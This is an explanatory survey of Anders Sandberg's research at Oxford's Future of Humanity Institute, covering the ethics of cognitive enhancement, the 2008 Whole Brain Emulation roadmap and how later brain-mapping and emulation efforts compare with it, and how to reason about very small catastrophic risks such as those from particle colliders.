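# Anders Sandberg's research at the Future of Humanity Institute, 2006 to 2024

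## Joining the institute and the ethics of human enhancement, 2006 to 2013

Anders Sandberg is a Swedish researcher who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford, from 2006 until it closed in April 2024. He trained in computational neuroscience, the study of the brain using mathematical models, and later published on human enhancement, brain emulation, threats to human survival and extraterrestrial life.

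Sandberg's doctorate, from Stockholm University, was about memory. His staff profile on the University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty's website, *Anders Sandberg*, lists it as a computer science degree with a thesis on attractor networks, which are networks of simulated neurons that can recover a whole stored pattern from a fragment of it. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, who want technology to extend human lifespans and abilities far beyond their present limits.

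Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist who gave Oxford more than £70 million. Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* that FHI's share was small, enough to pay a few people for three years. Sandberg interviewed in July 2005 and started the following January as one of three salaried researchers under Bostrom. On its first web page, the institute said it hoped to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects".

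FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, examined the ethics of using biotechnology on healthy people. The European Union funded it from 2006 to 2008. The EU's research database, CORDIS, lists four areas: cognition, mood, sporting performance and life extension. Oxford worked on cognition, and FHI shared the work with the neighbouring Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which formally employed Sandberg until 2007. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that the staff did what the grant required while keeping time for the questions they cared about most.

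Some of those questions lay well outside enhancement, and Sandberg has returned to them throughout his career. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. Exploratory engineering uses known physics to estimate a lower bound on what an unbuilt technology could achieve. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between expecting many alien civilizations and seeing none.

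### What counts as enhancement

The main survey to come out of the Oxford work was Bostrom and Sandberg's *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009). It defines cognitive enhancement as the "amplification or extension of core capacities of the mind", whether through improvements inside the head or in outside systems that handle information. This breadth is important to the argument, because if education, a notebook and a search engine all count as enhancement, then someone who objects to a memory pill has to explain how the pill differs from them.

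Bostrom and Sandberg distinguish enhancement from therapy but play down the distinction's importance. Therapy corrects a specific, identifiable fault, while enhancement improves some mental subsystem in another way. But a person with a naturally poor memory who takes a memory drug counts as enhanced, and may still remember less than someone with early Alzheimer's disease, whose treatment would count as therapy.

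Bostrom and Sandberg's survey of methods runs from classrooms to brain implants, and the largest gains it reports come from old mental techniques. Competitive memorizers mostly use the method of loci, in which they imagine walking through a building and leaving a vivid object in each room for each item they want to recall. Such techniques can improve performance by 1,000 per cent or more on a narrow task such as memorizing digits, though they seem to do little for complex everyday activities. For biomedical methods, Bostrom and Sandberg gave a rule of thumb in 2009 of a 10 to 20 per cent improvement on typical test tasks. Drugs were attractive because a modest gain in a general ability might help with every task that uses it. One such ability is working memory, the small store of items a person can hold in mind at once. Modafinil, a drug for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, had improved working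 memory in healthy volunteers, especially the weaker performers.

Bostrom and Sandberg had larger reservations about more exotic methods. Geneticists had bred mice with extra copies of one component of a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned faster and remembered longer, but were also more sensitive to some kinds of pain. Magnetic stimulation of the brain improved scores on several laboratory tasks, but it carried a risk of seizures, and Bostrom and Sandberg doubted that it would ever be practical. They thought a healthy person could get nearly the same benefits as those of an implant, more cheaply and safely, by using their eyes, fingers and voice.

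They expected many techniques to prove weaker than their promoters claimed, but argued that small gains add up across a population. They cited an estimate that one extra IQ point raises income by 2.1 per cent for men and 3.6 per cent for women, and economic models of the harm lead in drinking water does by slightly lowering intelligence. They found it plausible that a small increase in intelligence would do about as much good as a small decrease does harm. This is the shakiest step in the survey, because avoiding brain damage and improving a healthy brain may not be symmetrical, and a drug that raises working-memory scores does not necessarily raise general intelligence.

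### Fairness, arms races and drug licensing

Bostrom and Sandberg argue that whether taking an enhancer is cheating depends on the rules of the activity, just as picking up the ball is a foul in soccer but allowed in handball. A student who takes Ritalin (methylphenidate, a stimulant for attention disorders) has an unfair advantage over classmates who cannot get it if school is a competition for grades. But if the purpose of school is learning, taking the drug seems more like taking notes or starting revision early.

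Positional goods, whose value depends on other people not having them, pose a harder problem. If a better memory were worth having only because it put its owner ahead, everyone could pay for enhancement and gain nothing. Bostrom and Sandberg reply that most mental capacities have value beyond competitive advantage. A good memory is worth having even if everyone else has one, and other people benefit when a cleverer person solves a problem that society faces.

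They concede that competition could still push people into enhancing themselves. Passengers might come to prefer airlines whose crews take alertness drugs, and workers who refused could lose their jobs. They compare enhancement to literacy, which modern societies impose on everyone and which changes how the brain processes language, yet hardly anybody resents it. The comparison works well for coercion but less well for safety, because people have centuries of experience with reading but no experience of taking a new drug daily for decades.

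They mostly complicate the question of inequality. Enhancers might be expensive, like good schools, or cheap, like caffeine. If drugs help weaker performers most, as some early studies suggested, the gap in ability could shrink even if richer people got access first.

Bostrom and Sandberg's most concrete complaint is about medical regulation. Regulators license drugs to treat diseases, so a company would struggle to win approval for a pill that only improved cognition in healthy people. Every drug then on sale with some enhancing effect had begun as a treatment, for instance for narcolepsy or Alzheimer's disease. They think this system encourages doctors to widen diagnoses such as attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to include people who would simply benefit from better concentration. It also favours patients with the connections to find a sympathetic doctor.

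One remedy they suggest is to allow any enhancer that is no riskier than smoking, mountain climbing or horse riding. Another is a licence for riskier enhancers, open to people who can show that they understand the dangers. They acknowledge that people with low cognitive ability, who may have the most to gain, could find the licence's requirements hard to meet.

None of this answers the objection that people should leave human nature alone. The philosopher Michael Sandel had argued for respecting "the Given", and the bioethicist Leon Kass feared that parents would come to treat children as products. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord had already offered a reply in a 2006 paper on what they called the reversal test. Someone who thinks that raising human intelligence would be bad, and that lowering it would be bad too, needs to give some reason to believe that the present level is the best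 one. One serious candidate is that natural selection set the level over a very long time.

### Why evolution has not done it already

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) take up that reason and try to say when it should count. They first grant the sceptic that nobody fully understands the human body, and that even ordinary medicine, with large clinical trials behind it, has promoted diets and drugs that turned out to be harmful. They agree that it would therefore be surprising if amateurs at brain design could easily improve a healthy brain.

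They first describe a proposal as a pair (α, A), where α is the intervention, such as a drug, and A is the trait it should produce, such as better memory. They then ask, if A would be an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge and accept three kinds of answer to it.

A proposed enhancement may pass because trade-offs have changed since humans were hunter-gatherers. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of body mass but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. A brain that needed more energy would have been dangerous for hunter-gatherers who often went short of food, but burning extra calories is hardly a problem for someone living near a supermarket.

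A proposed enhancement may also pass the test because what people value differs from what natural selection favours. Selection spreads traits that leave more surviving offspring and kin, while people who use contraception want something else. Bostrom and Sandberg require anyone who makes this argument to explain how the new trait would have reduced reproductive success, and to judge that drawback acceptable. A drug that made people more compassionate, for example, might have left our ancestors too ready to spare their enemies, a drawback many people would now gladly accept. If nobody can think of a drawback, there is probably one that nobody has noticed, and it could be a serious side effect.

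The remaining possibility is that evolution could not produce the improvement. Some things, such as a titanium skeleton, are beyond what an organism can build. In other cases every small step towards a better design makes things worse. People might be healthier without an appendix, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a large one, so selection may have been unable to eliminate it. Evolution may also have had too little time. The time a beneficial mutation takes to spread is inversely proportional to the advantage it gives. On the figures Bostrom and Sandberg use, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. With a 10 per cent advantage it needs 92 generations, about 2,300 years. The ability to digest milk in adulthood has been spreading for only 5,000 to 10,000 years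 and has not reached everyone, which is why lactase pills pass the test.

Their discussion of concentration drugs illustrates the procedure. Here α is a stimulant and A is the ability to stay with an abstract task for hours. Among hunter-gatherers, awareness of the surroundings gave warning of predators and enemies, and few activities rewarded shutting everything else out. In schools and offices, sustained concentration is more useful than that awareness, and its old disadvantage has shrunk. "Changed trade-offs" is therefore a plausible explanation of why people do not already have more of A, and the general suspicion about tampering with nature no longer applies. Clinical trials are still needed to find out whether this particular drug works and what else it does to the body.

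The case for drugs that reduce the need for sleep is weaker. Sleep saves energy, which matters less when food is plentiful, but it also has other functions that scientists understand poorly. A person who overrides it may be giving up something important.

When there is no plausible explanation of why the trait is as it is, Bostrom and Sandberg advise great caution unless there is other good evidence, such as long experience with the intervention. If several explanations conflict, the choice is between taking a gamble and doing more research.

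The test's weak point is the evolutionary explanation. A story about predators, for example, is easy to invent and hard to check, and the procedure requires only that it be plausible. Two people with different hopes for a drug could therefore reach opposite verdicts without either making an obvious mistake. Bostrom and Sandberg reduce this problem by presenting the test as a supplement to clinical trials, used to choose what to study and to decide how suspicious to be of a good result. That role seems about right. They later revised the idea with van der Merwe in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021).

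### Memory, love and the climate

Other papers from these years examined interventions that were not mainly meant to improve performance. In *The Normativity of Memory Modification* (2008), the philosopher S. Matthew Liao and Sandberg asked what could be wrong with dulling or erasing a memory. A person who does so might lose touch with the truth, stop feeling appropriate guilt or grief, know less about who they are, or forget something they have a duty to remember. Liao and Sandberg concluded that individuals should decide for themselves unless they have such a duty or the modification would seriously harm them or others.

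Love drugs affect both people in a relationship, a difficulty that the earlier work had mostly avoided. In *Neuroenhancement of Love and Marriage* (2008), Sandberg and Julian Savulescu, the philosopher who directed the Uehiro Centre, argued that couples could reasonably use biological help alongside counselling to maintain their relationship. They drew on research into the hormones behind pair bonding in animals.

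In *If I Could Just Stop Loving You* (2013), Brian Earp, Olga Wudarczyk, Sandberg and Savulescu considered the opposite case, drugs that might weaken an attachment, such as that of a woman who cannot bring herself to leave a violent partner. They supported using such drugs only if the love was clearly harmful, the person wanted the treatment, it served that person's own deeper goals, and ending the attachment without help might be impossible. Families or governments could misuse the drugs on people whose love they disapproved of. Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu wrote a separate paper in 2014 on the threat of high-tech "conversion" therapy for sexual minorities.

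*Human Engineering and Climate Change* (2012), by Liao, Sandberg and the philosopher Rebecca Roache, caused anger. They proposed that modifying people might be less risky than geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the planet's climate. A patch could make meat mildly nauseating. Parents could use embryo selection or hormones to have smaller children, who would eat less and use fewer resources. They estimated that cutting average height in the United States by 15 centimetres would lower metabolic rates by 15 to 18 per cent. They also suggested cognitive enhancement to lower birth rates, and drugs such as the hormone oxytocin to make people more altruistic.

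After Liao described the ideas in an interview with *The Atlantic*, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben ranked them among the worst climate solutions anyone had proposed, and other critics spoke of eugenics. The three philosophers answered that every measure would be voluntary, perhaps with a tax break, and that they had argued only for taking such measures seriously. They added that human engineering could widen people's choices, since a family with a fixed emissions allowance might prefer three small children to a strict limit of two. The reply addresses coercion of adults but is less convincing for children, who would live with a height their parents had chosen for the sake of the climate.

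Hopes for oxytocin rested partly on an early experiment in which a nasal spray seemed to make people more trusting. But *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (Declerck, Boone, Pauwels and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test with 677 participants and found no overall effect on trust.

### What the drugs turned out to do

The evidence on drugs meant to improve thinking is better, but the results are mildly disappointing. Researchers usually report the effect as a standardized mean difference, which is the difference between the average scores on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

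Roberts, Jones, Sumnall and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled placebo-controlled experiments on people who were not short of sleep. Modafinil had an overall effect size of 0.12. Methylphenidate had an overall effect size of 0.21, with the largest effects on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). Amphetamine showed no reliable benefit. Kredlow, Keshishian, Oppenheimer and Otto (2019), in *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*, found an effect size of 0.10 for modafinil.

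An effect of 0.12 is very small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person on the drug would outscore a randomly chosen person on placebo about 53 times in 100. These figures cannot be compared directly with the old rule of thumb of 10 to 20 per cent, which used a different scale, but they give little support to the larger hopes. They also come from single doses and short laboratory tests, whereas Bostrom and Sandberg had asked in 2009 for long studies of how enhancers affect everyday life.

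In a later experiment, Bowman, Coghill, Murawski and Bossaerts (*Not so smart?*, 2023) gave 40 healthy adults a task somewhat closer to real work, which was to choose the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. Each person tried it on each of three drugs (methylphenidate, modafinil and dextroamphetamine) and on a placebo. On the drugs they spent more time and made more moves, but the moves were worse. People who did better than average on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and vice versa. This fits the older hint that weaker performers benefit most, but suggests that stronger ones may do worse. It is also a reason for caution about the evolutionary test, since a concentration drug can easily pass it and still leave people working harder for a poorer result.

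### Why the institute moved on

FHI had begun to wind down its enhancement work long before those trials. Sandberg writes that by about 2010 the field's likely impact over the coming years looked minor compared with that of global catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. The academic debate had also largely settled into a number of fixed positions, so another paper was unlikely to change many minds. The judgement that the impact would be minor has held up well, at least for drugs.

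The change suited FHI's preference for starting work on neglected subjects and leaving them once other people had taken them up. Sandberg did not stop working on enhancement entirely. In 2013 he co-wrote a review with Martin Dresler and others on ways of improving cognition without drugs. In 2018 he co-wrote a paper on "brainjacking", in which an attacker takes control of a patient's brain implant, and its implications for the patient's autonomy.

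## The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap of 2008 and how it has fared

While the enhancement project was still running, Sandberg and Bostrom took up a more drastic idea, copying an entire brain into a computer. FHI held a workshop on it in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The participants worked on neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. They set aside ethics and personal identity to concentrate on whether it was feasible. Sandberg and Bostrom then expanded the workshop's white paper into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which they called only a first draft.

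A whole brain emulation is a software model of a particular brain, built from a detailed scan, that behaves essentially like the original. The term "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets a modern laptop run games for an old console by reproducing how the console's parts work. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation, which only has to reproduce a system's outward results.

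Their formal version describes a brain by its state x at time t and a rule f that turns that state and the current inputs I into the next state, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A simulation may use any rule that gives the right outputs to within some tolerance, but an emulation has to use f itself, although it may label the states differently. No copy could follow its original exactly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny differences growing over time. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

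*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not.

The proposed method starts with a dead brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images, traces every neuron across the slices, finds the synapses (the junctions that pass signals between neurons) and estimates how each part behaves. A computer then runs the equations for all the parts together, connected to a simulated body in simulated surroundings.

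Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that a complete list of the brain's parts, with the local rules by which each part changes, would be enough to emulate a brain without knowing how it produces thought. They also assume that a computer can calculate whatever in the brain affects behaviour, that scientists can model the parts accurately, and that people could build a machine able to run the resulting model.

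### How much detail is enough

The plan depends on scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour can be predicted without modelling its smallest parts. Physicists can predict a laser's beam without following each atom, but they cannot ignore the small eddies in turbulent water, because these keep changing the large ones.

If the brain were like turbulent water, events below any level of detail would keep altering what happened above it. A model at that level would not contain the causes of its next state, so it could be a simulation but never an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that proof that the brain works this way would make whole brain emulation infeasible. They mention experiments in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision. This counts against models that average over groups of neurons, but leaves open whether a model of individual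 neurons would be detailed enough.

The roadmap adapts a scale of eleven emulation levels from John Fiala, a workshop participant. The table below gives the computing power that Sandberg and Bostrom thought a human emulation would need at each level. It also gives two forecasts of the earliest year in which $1 million would buy that much power, one based on the trend in supercomputers and the other on the slower trend in commodity computers.

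| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstract mental functions | no estimate | – | – |
| 2 | Connections between brain regions | no estimate | – | – |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons firing (a spiking network) | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Electrical currents and ion channels within neurons | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
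| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals within neurons | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | Positions of those complexes in the cell | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate | – | – |

In an informal poll of about a dozen workshop participants, most favoured levels 4 to 6. Two thought coarser models might work, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. The group agreed that levels 4 to 6 would require scans with a resolution of 5×5×50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. These answers were hunches, and even the range most participants favoured is wide, since level 6 needs ten million times as much computing power as level 4.

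### Checking the computing forecast

For a project with $1 billion to spend, Sandberg and Bostrom subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates and 19.1 from the commodity dates. This puts the arrival of a machine capable of 10^18 operations per second around 2008 on the supercomputer forecast and 2023 on the commodity forecast. The first supercomputer to pass that mark on the standard public benchmark was Frontier, which cost about $600 million and is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It did so in May 2022, about a year before the later forecast date and 14 years after the earlier one.

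The optimistic date was already wrong when the roadmap came out. The fastest computer of 2008, Roadrunner, performed about 10^15 operations per second and cost around $100 million. The supercomputer column in the table starts from Roadrunner as though it had cost $1 million. A formula in the roadmap's own appendix uses the real price and gives about 2026 for a $1 million machine and 2015 for a $1 billion one. So the underlying trend was too fast by about seven years, and the mistake about price accounts for the rest of the error. At Frontier's price, $1 million in 2022 bought about 2×10^15 operations per second, far below the table's figure for 2019.

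The requirement itself contains a smaller error. For a spiking network, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 connections, 10 operations per connection and 1,000 updates per second, which multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. The larger number agrees with a current estimate for simple neurons by Max Schons, who led the State of Brain Emulation project. The tenfold error moves the dates by only four to seven years, so it does not change the general picture.

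Operations per second are also an incomplete measure. Frontier's score comes from solving a large set of linear equations, which keeps processors busy with little waiting. Simulated neurons constantly exchange signals, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China with 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a human brain. It used 14,000 graphics processors and ran 120 times slower than real time.

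The Fudan simulation also lacked a real wiring diagram. The researchers guessed the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution about a million times too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron between a fifth and a tenth of its natural number of synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected the most likely obstacles to be computing power and the cost of scanning. Scanning has been expensive, but the larger problem has been working out what values to use in the equations.

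### Could anyone have emulated a worm in 2008?

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that there did "not appear to exist any obstacles to attempting to emulate an invertebrate organism today". They were right about computing power. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple neurons, and the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300. Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986 after some 15 years of tracing neurons by hand.

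Researchers lacked measurements of how the neurons of the worm C. elegans behave, a gap the roadmap mentions. When volunteers started the OpenWorm project in 2011, they had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that let charged particles into a cell, and had to borrow values from other species. OpenWorm's virtual worm can crawl, but it cannot yet learn or find its way by smell or temperature as a real one does. A more recent model, BAAIWorm, responds to simple sensory signals and moves in a realistic zigzag.

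The worm is small but hard to study because its head swings by nearly twice its width every second and its body bends into loops, so software loses track of which glowing dot is which neuron. The best recordings capture about half of the neurons at once, for a few minutes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously. The 2008 claim is therefore true if it refers only to an attempt, but it made success sound much closer than it was.

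### Flies, fish and mice

Progress on the fruit fly has been faster. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a complete wiring map of an adult female brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In September 2026 *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of the male, the largest brain map so far. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system includes all 166,000* puts the total at 166,000 neurons.

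Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female map into a working model in 2024. They modelled every neuron with the same kind of simple equation, then simulated sugar signals in the taste neurons and let the activity spread. The model predicted which neurons would respond and identified circuits behind feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information about function. But the model covers only a few behaviours, and most of its neurons stayed silent during the feeding test.

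In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a virtual fly body, and its chief executive announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the demonstration worked. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and converts it into a command such as "walk" or "groom". The body model can already walk and groom, and it moves the legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord control these movements, and Eon simulated none of them. A script that made the body groom when dusty, eat when it found sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

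Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want emulation to succeed. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, points out in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that such a body could make even random signals look like fly behaviour. It wants researchers to compare the activity inside a model with the activity inside a living fly. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, who took part in the 2007 workshop and had advised Eon not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Eon was more modest in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which describes the fly as "very much a work-in-progress".

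Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus have tried to get both wiring and activity data from a single zebrafish larva. They recorded 70,000 of its neurons while it behaved, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and Schons expected the finished wiring map in 2026. Modellers need this kind of matched data most, because they can use the recordings to set the properties of neurons whose connections they already know.

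The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have manually corrected only a small fraction of it. The whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the best microscopes can record around a million at a time.

The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Mouse neurons are bigger and more tangled, and checking one can take 40 hours or more. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that checking a whole mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google software has since cut the labour of checking by a factor of about 80, and Schons now thinks a full mouse map could cost between $100 million and a few hundred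 million dollars. The cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent for a human brain project to stay within $1 billion.

### Why a wiring map is not an emulation

A neuroscientist who accepts scale separation can still object that scans miss much of what matters. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, and a synapse's strength depends on its chemistry. In 2023 Randi and colleagues tested how well the worm's wiring predicts its activity. They used light to activate neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded, for 23,433 pairs in all. The responses often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted. One reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to cells the releasing neuron does not touch.

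Learning adds to the difficulty, because a scan destroys the brain and so records each synapse at a single moment. It cannot show how the synapse would have changed later. A model with fixed connections might behave plausibly for a short time but be unable to form a memory.

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed using more than wiring. Their level 5 includes ion channels, and level 6 includes chemical concentrations. A model can represent a drifting neuropeptide as a concentration without following each molecule, so the worm experiment is compatible with scale separation. Scans are also capturing more information. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses, and fluorescent labels then show which proteins are present.

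This answers the objection in principle, but it makes the task much larger, since nobody knows how many kinds of molecule a scan would have to record. It also makes the idea hard to refute. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted a "falsifiable design", one with experiments to test its assumptions. Yet if an emulation fails, its builders can always say they needed one more level of detail. Small animals offer the best way around this problem, because researchers can add one kind of detail at a time and see whether the predictions improve. Schons thinks about $100 million could pay for a convincing emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, and that one could arrive in three to eight years.

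### Ethics, security and an early survey

Sandberg later took up the questions that the 2007 workshop had set aside. In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), he argued that researchers should assume an emulation could have any mental property of the original, and treat it accordingly. Researchers can follow this rule without settling what consciousness is. For example, a simulated mouse might suffer, so an experimenter should give it the simulated equivalent of a painkiller.

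In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley and Sandberg argued that emulation would probably be safer if it came early, while computers were still slow, because emulated people would then be few and expensive and everyone else would have time to adjust. They also thought much depended on computer security, because thieves who stole computing power or copied emulations could make the technology a source of conflict between states.

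Sandberg and Bostrom also surveyed people attending an FHI conference on machine intelligence in January 2011, and 35 of the 41 replied. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2150. The sample was small and limited to people interested enough in the subject to attend, so the survey is better evidence of what that community believed in 2011 than of when such machines would arrive.

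### Emulation and artificial intelligence since 2008

In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over artificial intelligence because its researchers could measure how far they were from success, for example by counting the neurons they had mapped or the operations a computer could perform. They thought AI researchers had no clear way to measure this.

AI has nevertheless advanced much further. AI systems now write software and prove new mathematical theorems, while no one has emulated a worm. AI developers did not need to know how far they had to go, since they could train a larger system and test what it could do. Emulation researchers have made progress on their measures, including a roughly hundredfold increase in the rate of recording neural activity. But those measures left out how many properties a model of each neuron needs, which is still unknown. The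 field is also very small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

The rise of AI has changed the reasons for pursuing emulation. In May 2023 Sandberg and the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, held a second workshop in Oxford, which considered whether emulation could arrive in time to make advanced AI safer. AI already helps by tracing neurons, but Schons doubts that it will speed up the rest of the work as much, because people still have to prepare and image physical tissue.

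Other groups are trying to model the human brain without copying it part by part. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. If such a model reproduced the recordings but not the processes that caused them, it would be a simulation in the roadmap's sense.

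Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 was detailed enough. Schons's optimistic estimate is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people, whereas the roadmap's goal was to copy a particular brain.

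## Catastrophic risk and the reach of future civilizations, 2008 to 2016

Sandberg also studied how humanity might be wiped out and how far a surviving civilization could spread. An argument of Bostrom's connects the two subjects. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) pointed out that the stars within reach could support an enormous number of happy lives, so every year of delay in settling them means a loss of potential lives. He estimated the loss at more than 10^13 potential lives per second, counting only biological humans in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

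Bostrom concluded that safety still matters far more than speed, because a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the settled galaxies stayed habitable for a billion years, one extra percentage point in the chance of reaching them would make up for ten million years of delay. Bostrom was addressing utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being. The argument has much less force for anyone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing. Those who accept the argument have reason to care about very small probabilities of disaster and about how much of the universe is reachable.

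### When the estimate itself may be wrong

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A, which is all the report provides. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that disaster would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The first term is still about one in a billion, but the second is one in a million. The total is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

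The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get. They divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because the physics of his time did not include radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

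They applied the idea to particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State, or the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. One fear was that a collider might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary atomic nuclei into more of itself. An influential analysis put that risk at less than two in a billion per year of running RHIC. But its argument had about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to a 0.3 per cent chance that the argument was flawed. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark did find a gap in it.

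The main worry about the LHC was that it would create a black hole that swallowed the planet. Ord and colleagues praised a safety study by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano because it did not depend on a single argument. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have left some inside the Earth without harming it. If both claims were wrong, fast-growing black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

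Ord and colleagues still did not think this was enough. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the second term of the formula has to stay below 1.5×10^-7. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same complaint about a talk at an FHI conference in which Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40, which no human argument is reliable enough to support.

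The main difficulty is estimating P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. Something may be safe even if the proof of its safety is flawed. If P(X|not A) were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the report's original figure would barely change. The formula therefore shows that a tiny risk estimate needs support from outside the argument that produced it, preferably from independent arguments, but it does not show that the LHC was dangerous.

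Another objection is Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes it as the worry that, if tiny probabilities matter, a big enough imagined disaster could rule out almost any action. Ord and colleagues reply with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can suggest how dropping it would end the world, so not dropping it seems equally risky and the two risks cancel out. This reply doesn't cover cases where someone has described a mechanism that hardly anyone believes in.

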